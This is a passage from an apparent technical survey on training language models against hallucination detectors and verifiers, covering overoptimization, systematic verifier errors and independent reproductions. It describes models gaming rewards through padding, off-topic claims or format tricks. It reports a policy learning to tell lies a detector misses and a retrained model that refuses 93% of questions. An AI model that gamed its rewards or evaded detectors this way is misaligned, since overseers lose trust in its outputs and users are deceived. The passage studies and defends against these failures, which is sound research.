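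The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point, but at least one of these, a set of competition problems called MATH, is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities. The original Gemma scored only 23.3 on MATH in Goodfire's setup, while Google reports 83.8 for the same model. Because Goodfire's setup captured so little of the model's math ability, it may also have missed a decline.

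### A single grader and a single model

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, using the same instructions and search tools for both. If Gemini tends to reject true claims about obscure subjects, the probes will learn to do the same, the policy will learn to retract such claims, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

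Gemini can also be lenient when grading corrections. The policy had cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" on how cancer cells resist dying. In its revision, it wrote that no such study existed and that many studies had explored the connection. Gemini graded the error as fixed because the new statement was true, even though the revision still gave readers no source.

The results come from one 12-billion-parameter model, tested on prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. All the prompts ask for as many specific details as possible, which encourages hallucinations. The original Gemma made more than 17 unsupported claims per answer, over a quarter of all its claims. If a model made fewer mistakes, a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms, and RLFR trains the policy to act on those too.

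### Later work on probe rewards

Another group has since used a probe's score as a reward for answering questions from supplied documents. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, divide the work among three copies of a model. One rewrites the question, another selects documents, and the third writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

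$$R=\alpha\,\text{F1}-\lambda H$$

The F1 term measures how closely the answer matches a reference answer, and $H$ is a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the risk of hallucination. The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. The F1 term alone hardly discourages unsupported additions. For example, an answer can correctly give 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and add a rivet count that isn't in the documents.

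The probe measures the average size of the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Jia and colleagues trained it on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then kept both the probe and the model's main weights fixed. Each copy of the model had its own small set of trainable additions. This setup is a weaker safeguard than Goodfire's separate copy if the additions are active when the probe is applied.

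On RAGTruth, the system gave a smaller share of answers with unsupported claims than the strongest competing multi-agent system, by 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 with Llama 3 8B and 3.3 with Llama 2 13B. Accuracy also improved on average for all three models. The result is somewhat surprising, because TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions and has no documents to be faithful to. The work extends the evidence for probe rewards beyond Gemma and Goodfire, but the system doesn't revise its claims or write long answers from memory, so these results can't confirm RLFR's 58% figure.

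## When training improves the score but not the truthfulness

A detector's score can keep rising during training after the model has stopped becoming more truthful. The model can raise the score by giving short answers or adding irrelevant padding. More seriously, it may learn to make the kinds of false statement that the detector misses.

### Why a higher score can mean more error

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and the modern wording dates from 1996. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show one reason for it with the simple model from the earlier best-of-N example, in which a response's score $S$ is its true quality $T$ plus an independent error $E$ (both normally distributed,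 with an average error of zero). If $\mu$ is the average quality, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose a model's biographies have an average factual precision of 60%, and both the true precision and the detector's error have a standard deviation of 10 points. A biography that scores 80% then has an expected precision of 70%, so the detector overrates it by 10 points on average. One that scores 90% has an expected precision of 75%, so the detector overrates it by 15 points on average. Selecting for higher scores therefore yields more precise biographies, but the detector also overrates them by more.

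The problem gets worse as training makes responses more alike. If the standard deviation of the responses' true precision falls to 5 points and the error stays the same, only a fifth of any lead in the score reflects a real difference.

In this model, quality still rises with the score. It can fall if the detector has a blind spot, meaning a type of false response that it scores above true ones. Suppose half of a model's responses are true and score 0.80, and one in a thousand falls in the blind spot and scores 0.99. The rest are ordinary false responses that score 0.10. Best-of-N then gives these results:

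| Responses sampled | Average score of the chosen response | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 36.8% |

A developer who watched only the score would see it improve steadily. Reinforcement learning can reach the same point with small groups of responses, because each update makes responses that fall in the detector's blind spots more common in the next batch.

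### How far a model can move before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall, which they call overoptimization. Their experiments concerned general human preferences rather than facts. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model to score well on one of these, and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

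They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-N, the usual formula is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from the rank of the chosen response. Let $u$ be the share of possible responses that score below it. For a single random response, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of N responses, the density of $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, which gives the formula. The divergence is 1.40 for ten responses and 5.91 for a thousand.

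The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound in general. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples it draws. The same limit applies to a yes-or-no detector that passes half of all responses, because once one response passes, no further sample can score higher.

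With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it erodes, with separate values for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gain eroded more slowly with larger reward models, and more training data also helped. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

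Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since linked the safe distance to the amount of data behind the reward. If people or a stronger model have compared $M$ pairs of responses, and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, increasing it further mostly exploits errors in the reward model. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula fitted well when a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the judgements, but Aouad and colleagues tested it by choosing among and reweighting existing responses, not by training a policy.

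### Random errors and repeated errors

A detector's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes will do in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates random errors, which depend only on whether a response is right, from systematic ones, which depend on some other property of it. With purely random errors, the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses shrinks by a factor of

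$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

A detector that flags 70% of hallucinations and 10% of sound statements therefore gives a signal 60% as strong as a perfect detector's. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. The model can learn to trigger the detector's systematic errors, but not its random ones.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in the verifier for a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed down, stalled at a lower level or collapsed, and neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted which. Verifiers that accept too much deserve particular attention. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on imperfect rewards and also scored every response with an exact program to measure the true reward. Training with one lenient verifier led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards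 in every replication, and a second lenient verifier lowered it even more.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way* that a verifier's errors do more harm when many prompts share the same one. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of errors fixed but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, with a true accuracy of 97.4%. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0% and true accuracy was 84.0%.

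The model uses the same weights for every problem, so if only one of the 64 problems rewards a particular wrong answer, training on the other 63 discourages it. If all 64 reward it, every update can reinforce it. The ten runs varied widely around the average of 16.0%, with a median of 11% and one run ending at 56%. At a higher learning rate, however, the shared error grew sharply in all ten runs.

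For a hallucination detector, this suggests that accepting a wrong birthplace for one obscure person, because of one bad web page, is a minor problem compared with accepting vague claims on every topic. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a verifier. Both removed the same number of errors, but the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. Developers should therefore first fix the errors that recur across prompts.

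### When a lie detector made models more deceptive

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector influences training but a falsehood it misses gets a higher reward than the truth. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one prompt, an app's internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the supplied text, so in this report's terms every lie is an intrinsic hallucination.

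The detector was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data, with correct labels, and used it to label preferences for the rest. The setup imitates a company with inexpensive reviewers who prefer convincing lies and expensive reviewers who recognise them. Whenever the detector flags a reply, an expensive reviewer checks it. This leads to the following rewards:

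| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Detected lie | −1 |

If a reply's chance of winning a comparison is proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its own formula.) DPO trained directly on the resulting pairs. For GRPO, a separate reward model learned to predict the preferences, then scored the policy's new replies.

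The outcome under GRPO depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. Below about 75%, more than 85% of the policy's replies were deceptive. DPO's deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. These are results for individual models on 100 prompts, except for the original model's rate:

| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive replies |
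|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A lie should have been a bad bet for a policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch. If $t$ is the true positive rate, such a lie earns an average of

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

This is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if $t$ is below 1/3. The GRPO policies lied even when the detection rate was much higher, because they had learned to produce mostly lies that the detector missed.

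A strong KL penalty could prevent this. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70% and the KL coefficient was below 0.05, around 90% of replies were undetected lies. Raising the coefficient reduced the deception rate towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 90%, the coefficient mattered much less, probably because the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common.

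The turning point depends on the reward model, so 75% isn't a safety standard. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave put the turning point at about 60% for their usual reward model and 75% for a more capable one, which was better at predicting which lies the detector would miss. A stronger reward model can therefore require a better detector. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters on one dataset, and they labelled replies as deceptive using GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

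The high detection rates also depended on someone dealing with the false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful replies. In the main experiment, the expensive reviewers cleared those replies. A preliminary version didn't use these reviewers, so a flag lowered the reward even for a true reply. That version worked about as well until the true positive rate passed 90%. Deception then increased again, possibly because the false alarms helped the reward model learn how the detector worked.

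### How far this applies to hallucinations

Under most factuality rewards, a hallucination that the detector misses gets no more reward than a correct claim would have. This may explain why reinforcement learning from feature rewards reduced hallucinations, even though Goodfire's detector caught only 56% of them at run time. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detector that weak led to a model that lied almost all the time.

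A missed hallucination can still earn more than an honest "I don't know". Suppose a claim earns 1 if the detector passes it and −1 if the detector flags it, while abstaining earns 0. With a true positive rate of $t$ and a false positive rate of $f$, making a claim that has a chance $p$ of being true pays if

$$p>\frac{2t-1}{2(t-f)}$$

With a perfect detector, guessing scores better on average than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 1/2, as in the earlier section on abstention. With a detector that catches 70% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones, that threshold falls to 1/3. If the detector catches only 50% of false claims, guessing scores better on average however small the chance of being right. These figures assume that the model can't predict which false claims will pass. If it learns to, guessing gains an even larger advantage.

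Graders can also bring back an incentive to give false answers. Cundy and Gleave, and Gao and colleagues, warn that human feedback can reward answers that only look right. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, using a general quality judge slightly increased hallucinations in long answers. A reward that adds a style score to a factuality score can recreate the ordering of 2, 1 and −1, because a confident falsehood that passes the detector earns both scores, a cautious true answer may earn only the factuality score, and a detected falsehood loses it.

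The two cases also differ in what information the model has. In DolusChat the truth was in the prompt, so the model could always have reported it. A model that answers from memory often lacks the fact, and can then only abstain or change the kind of mistake it makes. Training against a detector that reads activations could also remove most errors but leave those based on strong associations, which Cheang and colleagues found such detectors often miss. The detector's score would then improve more than the model's truthfulness.

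### Better detectors and smaller changes to the model

A more accurate detector is the most direct safeguard. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models not used in the training checked it again. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted as met and counted how many all three models rejected.

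| Verifier | Agreement with the panel | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weaker verifier, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the score had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward was still rising. With the stronger verifier, the HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training.

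Even an accurate verifier can't correct a reward based on the wrong criteria. Here, about 90% of the criteria's weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. When the panel judged medical answers against the criteria, it preferred the model trained with the stronger verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained one on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 1.10 lower on relevance.

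In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Cundy and Gleave's results fit this, since the strong penalty kept the policy too close to an honest reference model to learn successful lies. The penalty only helps if the reference model is honest, and it can also prevent real improvements.

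DPO probably did better in Cundy and Gleave's experiment because training on fixed examples reduces exploration. The policy got no feedback on whether its own new replies would pass the detector. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimization also affects DPO and similar methods, whose results get worse when the trained model moves too far from the original.

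### Detectors and audits kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend a second detector that has no influence on training. If the training score keeps rising while the second detector's score stalls or falls, the developer should stop and look at the responses. Scale AI used a panel as its second detector. Meta's experiment used the original VeriScore as a weaker check of this kind, and Yu and colleagues had no such check on HARPO's hallucination rates.

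The second detector must make different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that each miss 30% of hallucinations will both miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but could both miss the same 30% if they share a weakness. The two verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment suggest that shared weaknesses are common. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often accepted a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. If a model was trained with a probe, a search-based check is likely to be more informative than a second probe trained on the same labels.

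A held-out detector also becomes a less reliable test each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Picking the best of 50 training runs by the detector's score is a form of best-of-N selection, and it will tend to favor a run whose errors the detector misses. The final test therefore needs a different detector or human labels.

Human audits can find errors that every automatic detector misses, if reviewers check responses that passed as well as those that were flagged. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's verifier reward rose while its correctness fell. Using audits to correct the training updates reversed this. Audits can therefore guide training as well as monitor it, but audits used for correction become part of the reward, so measuring the result still requires a separate sample.

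Random selection also prevents a model from learning which responses people will check. In Cundy and Gleave's main comparison, the detector approach used 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 replies. The same number of random checks would catch 45.5% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 0.64, still less than for the truth. (The paper gives −0.29, which doesn't follow from its formula.) When lies are rarer, a detector is more useful for finding them, and random checks are better for estimating how many remain. If reviewers check 300 random claims that passed the detector and find none false, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such claims are false.

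Reviewers need time and access to sources to do this well. A reviewer who checks only whether a citation looks plausible will make the same mistakes as a lenient detector.

### Retraining the detector as the model changes

A detector trained on a model's old mistakes may not recognise its new ones, so developers can retrain it during training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by extending their formula for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

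$$\beta d\log k$$

The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances can be added together. By this formula, retraining slows the erosion that $\beta$ describes but doesn't remove the random error that lowers $\alpha$.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hallucination detectors. One copy of a model, the generator, writes answers that contradict or add to a set of documents. Another copy, the detector, tries to recognise them. The generator trains while the detector stays fixed, and then the detector trains on the new answers. The generator's reward is the share of the detector's ten attempts that miss the hallucination, or zero if all ten miss it. This favours hallucinations that are difficult but possible to detect.

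Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to compare this with a fixed generator. The scores are average macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests for faithfulness to documents.

| | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed generator | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed generator was nearly as useful at first, but further training on its answers made the detector much worse. Both cases used the same amount of training, so the gain in the second round came from the new hallucinations. A detector based on Qwen2.5-7B also improved over three rounds on RAGTruth, from an F1 of 70.1 to 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. Most of that gain came from finding more hallucinations, and precision fell slightly.

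The generator also needed safeguards against reward hacking. It could do well by writing a faithful answer, which the detector would correctly pass but the system would record as an undetected hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore paid a reward only if the answer omitted the known correct answer or named something absent from the question and documents. They also penalised refusals and evasive answers. Without the first check, the average reward reached 1.0, but none of ten answers that they read contained a hallucination. With both safeguards, the average reward was only 0.29, but nine of ten answers contained one. (The published reward formula can't exceed 0.9 with ten attempts, so the run without the check must have used a slightly different version.)

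Yang and colleagues tested how well their detector finds hallucinations, but did not use it to train a more truthful model. Their generator also hallucinates on request, and these hallucinations may differ from the mistakes a model makes when asked to answer correctly. A developer who retrains a detector during factuality training would need fresh examples from the model being trained, labeled by people or by a search that doesn't depend on the old detector.

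## Independent tests of the training methods and of their metrics

Researchers usually test their own training methods, using a base model, test set and metric they chose. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues made the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods. They rebuilt each one in its original setup, then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same tests on all five resulting models. They could not fully reproduce any method's results, and on the common tests no method clearly improved on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the added training.

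Earlier sections described three of the five methods: FLAME, which trains a model on its own responses; KnowRL, which rewards abstention; and the method of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two are FactAlign and FAITH.

### FactAlign and FAITH

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response, whereas DPO needs pairs of responses. A response counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence counts as good if the evidence supports every claim in it. The model trains on both kinds of label for three rounds, writing new responses for each round. Huang and Chen also mix in general preference data unrelated to factuality.

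FactAlign raised the F1@100 of Gemma 2B from 61.7 to 86.5 out of 100. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, but the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. Recall in F1@100 is the number of supported claims divided by 100, capped at 1, and the original answers had only about 52 supported claims. Doubling the number of claims brings recall close to 1, which would raise F1@100 to about 87 even with no change in precision.

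Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tell the model how well it knows a question before it answers. They sample six answers to each training question. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is right, and is "honest" if all six mean the same, which gives four possible states. The prompt describes the state in words. The model first learns to imitate the reference answers, then trains with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, on the reward

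$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{answer is correct}]+R_{\text{state}}$$

where $R_{\text{state}}$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2. For new questions, a second model predicts the state, and a third uses Wikipedia passages to correct the answer.

The state term depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer to that question and can't favour one over another. The published results suggest that reinforcement learning mattered little anyway. On three sets of short questions, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.5% of the questions within its knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the state to the prompt raised this to 72.3%, reinforcement learning to 73.8%, and the corrector to 74.3%.

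### Rebuilding the methods in their original setups

The table compares published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. The first column shows where they tested a model released by the original team.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, standard training → FLAME | 42.3% → 47.9% | 51.6% → 54.2% |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
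| FactAlign, released Llama model: F1@100 | 80.0 → 87.3 | 41.5 → 44.1 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma 2B: F1@100 | 61.7 → 86.5 | 42.8 → 40.1 |
| KnowRL, released model: SimpleQA score | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: average gain from reinforcement learning | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FLAME still beat standard training on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Its lead over a model trained only with standard supervised fine-tuning shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. The low win rate is harder to interpret because Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for FLAME's code and reward models, which Lin and colleagues hadn't released, and for the original judge, which OpenAI had retired.

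The released FactAlign model held up better. It made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7, and slightly more supported ones, without writing longer answers. Its F1@100 rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points (95% confidence interval), and the gain persisted when Wikipedia replaced web search. Absolute scores were much lower than the published ones, partly because new versions of the test prompts lowered them by about 19 points.

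The retrained Gemma model got worse, but its training had left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen had already found that one round of training without this data lowered the score by 0.4 points, as the model began to repeat itself. Training on general data alone raised the score by 7.1 points, almost half of the 15.4-point gain from one round with both kinds of data. Much of FactAlign's gain therefore came from ordinary preference training.

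Independent testing reproduced KnowRL's score almost exactly, but the model had become much less useful. The score counts only the questions that the model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Retraining with the learning rate in the released code, ten times the one in the paper, produced a model that refused nearly everything. Retraining with the paper's settings and an initial round of supervised fine-tuning produced one that refused only about 0.2% of questions.

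The FactGRPO run gained about 1 point on biographies and 3 on general factual requests, compared with published gains of about 20 on each. The number of supported claims fell instead of rising. The run was much shorter than the original, which limits what it can show.

FAITH's gains from reinforcement learning appeared on only two of four question sets. The model almost never refused to answer, although between 17% and 56% of the questions in each set fell outside its estimated knowledge. This fits the published design, in which the model imitates reference answers and the reward has no bonus for refusing.

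### The same tests for every method

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the frozen Llama model. They used VeriScore to check the trained models' biographies and answers to general factual requests, and GPT-4o to grade short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

| Training | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined |
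|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision, but its biographies are the least useful because they average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FactGRPO answered the most SimpleQA questions correctly, but it got 18 more right than the untrained model and 380 more wrong. FLAME made 37 fewer errors than the untrained model and lost only two right answers. It would therefore score higher under almost any rule that penalises errors, but a single training run isn't enough to tell how reliable that improvement is.

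The untrained model already declined four-fifths of the SimpleQA questions, so methods that teach abstention had little room to help. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 17.0%, and FactGRPO to 23.1%. The other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model.

Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies and both after a language model had removed irrelevant claims. One was in the precision of FAITH's three-word answers. The other was in FactGRPO's F1@K, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342 with $K$ set at 20. This rise was not significant with $K$ set at 23, the median number of claims after the final FactGRPO run was added to the pool of models.

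Most of the changes in behaviour came from supervised fine-tuning. Later DPO or reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little. Their reinforcement learning runs were probably too short to settle the question, because the longer runs described earlier showed clear differences.

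### Paying for length, format and brevity

FactGRPO's reward gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with this method wrote that it might have no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The answer earned 0.93 from the factuality term and nothing for relevance. If it had stopped after admitting that it didn't know, the model would have made no claims and earned nothing for factuality. Winning the relevance comparison would have added only 0.10.

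The model that wrote this answer was trained without the relevance term, which the researchers left out of their first run. Restoring the term made no measurable difference. For every method that still produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained true but off-topic claims.

KnowRL's reward is designed for short questions with known answers. On open-ended requests, two of its three terms gave no useful signal, because the model didn't use the tags that the format term checks for, and the requests didn't supply the Wikipedia page title that the factuality term needs. After KnowRL training, the model's biographies became slightly longer and significantly less precise.

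FAITH's released code accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or if the reference answer contains it, so "Adams" would pass when the reference is "John Quincy Adams". This rule can reward incomplete answers, but it probably didn't cause the three-word biographies, because the model was already writing them before reinforcement learning. Imitating short reference answers is the more likely cause.

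Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers a higher score than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers the highest score, but only because every other model failed its format check and received −1. The five rewards ranked the answers differently, although all are meant to make models more factual.

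When a model answers from supplied documents, it can also earn a high score by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking and cites evidence that search tools with more precise citations copy more and seem less useful to readers. To remove trivially true statements, it checks each sentence against the question alone and drops those that need no supporting document. A similar check might catch some of the general statements about garden designers.

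### How much the metric changes the result

Several scoring choices changed the results by more than most of the training methods did.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general requests |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1@K falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
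| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on general requests rises from 10% to 78% |
| Replace GPT-4o with another judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

The first two effects exclude FAITH, whose answers were too short to compare.

When the same verifier checked claims against short passages from the subject's own Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's biography precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that the passages did, so most of the drop seems to come from missing evidence. The change also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

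The choice of $K$ is a known weakness. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports the number of supported claims instead of recall, on the grounds that the median is a poor estimate of how much a full answer should contain. Counting claims also has problems. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It also counted bare song titles as claims and gave separate credit to near-duplicates.

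Other metrics have similar problems. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with each other and often gave inaccurate estimates of a system's overall performance. The metrics were also biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of a source. *MedScore* (2025) found that the choice of verification method greatly affected the factuality scores of medical answers.

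Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the same difficulty with methods that change how a model chooses words. One such method seemed to add 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, but under stricter conditions it scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, a difference small enough to be chance. On one set of answers, the method scored 1 point above the unmodified model or 3 below it, depending on the instructions given to the judge, and 21 below it with a second judge. Small samples were also misleading, as asking a model to criticise and revise its own answers gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817.

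### What VeriScore's mistakes do to a filter and a reward

Two researchers in the reproduction study independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they compared. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They judged each claim only by the retrieved evidence, so a true claim that no search result supported still counted as unsupported.

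In the untrained model's biographies, VeriScore accepted about 35 of every 100 claims. If the audit's rates apply to them, the claims divide as follows:

| | VeriScore accepts | VeriScore rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the claim | 34 | 23 |
| Evidence doesn't support it | 1 | 42 |

The real precision would then be 57% rather than 35%. A filter that deleted every rejected claim would leave only one unsupported claim among 35, but it would also remove 40% of the supported claims. That could suit a medical reference tool, where an omission may do less harm than an error, but a general assistant would lose a lot of good information.

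In this example, VeriScore flags 98% of the unsupported claims (its true positive rate as a hallucination detector) and 40% of the supported ones (its false positive rate). If the errors were random, the reward signal would be about 57% as strong as a perfect verifier's. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that models can learn well from such a signal. On programming tasks, models trained with a verifier that was made to reject 40% of correct programs and accept 5% of wrong ones reached a peak score of 0.891. The peak was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, which makes the verdicts random. Nearly all these figures come from single runs.

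VeriScore's errors are unlikely to be random, because search results are more likely to confirm a well-known fact than an obscure one. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of true general statements about garden design but only 60% of true claims about a little-known designer. The model can then raise its score by replacing specific facts with general ones, even if it never writes anything false. The verifier's error rates may also change as the model makes this shift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of learning from noisy rewards, allows for such changes during training.

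False rejections do more damage when an answer loses its whole reward for one unsupported claim. If the verifier independently has a 40% chance of rejecting each supported claim, a fully supported answer passes 60% of the time with one claim but only 0.6% of the time with ten. The binary reward of Chen and colleagues avoids this particular problem because it penalises only contradictions.

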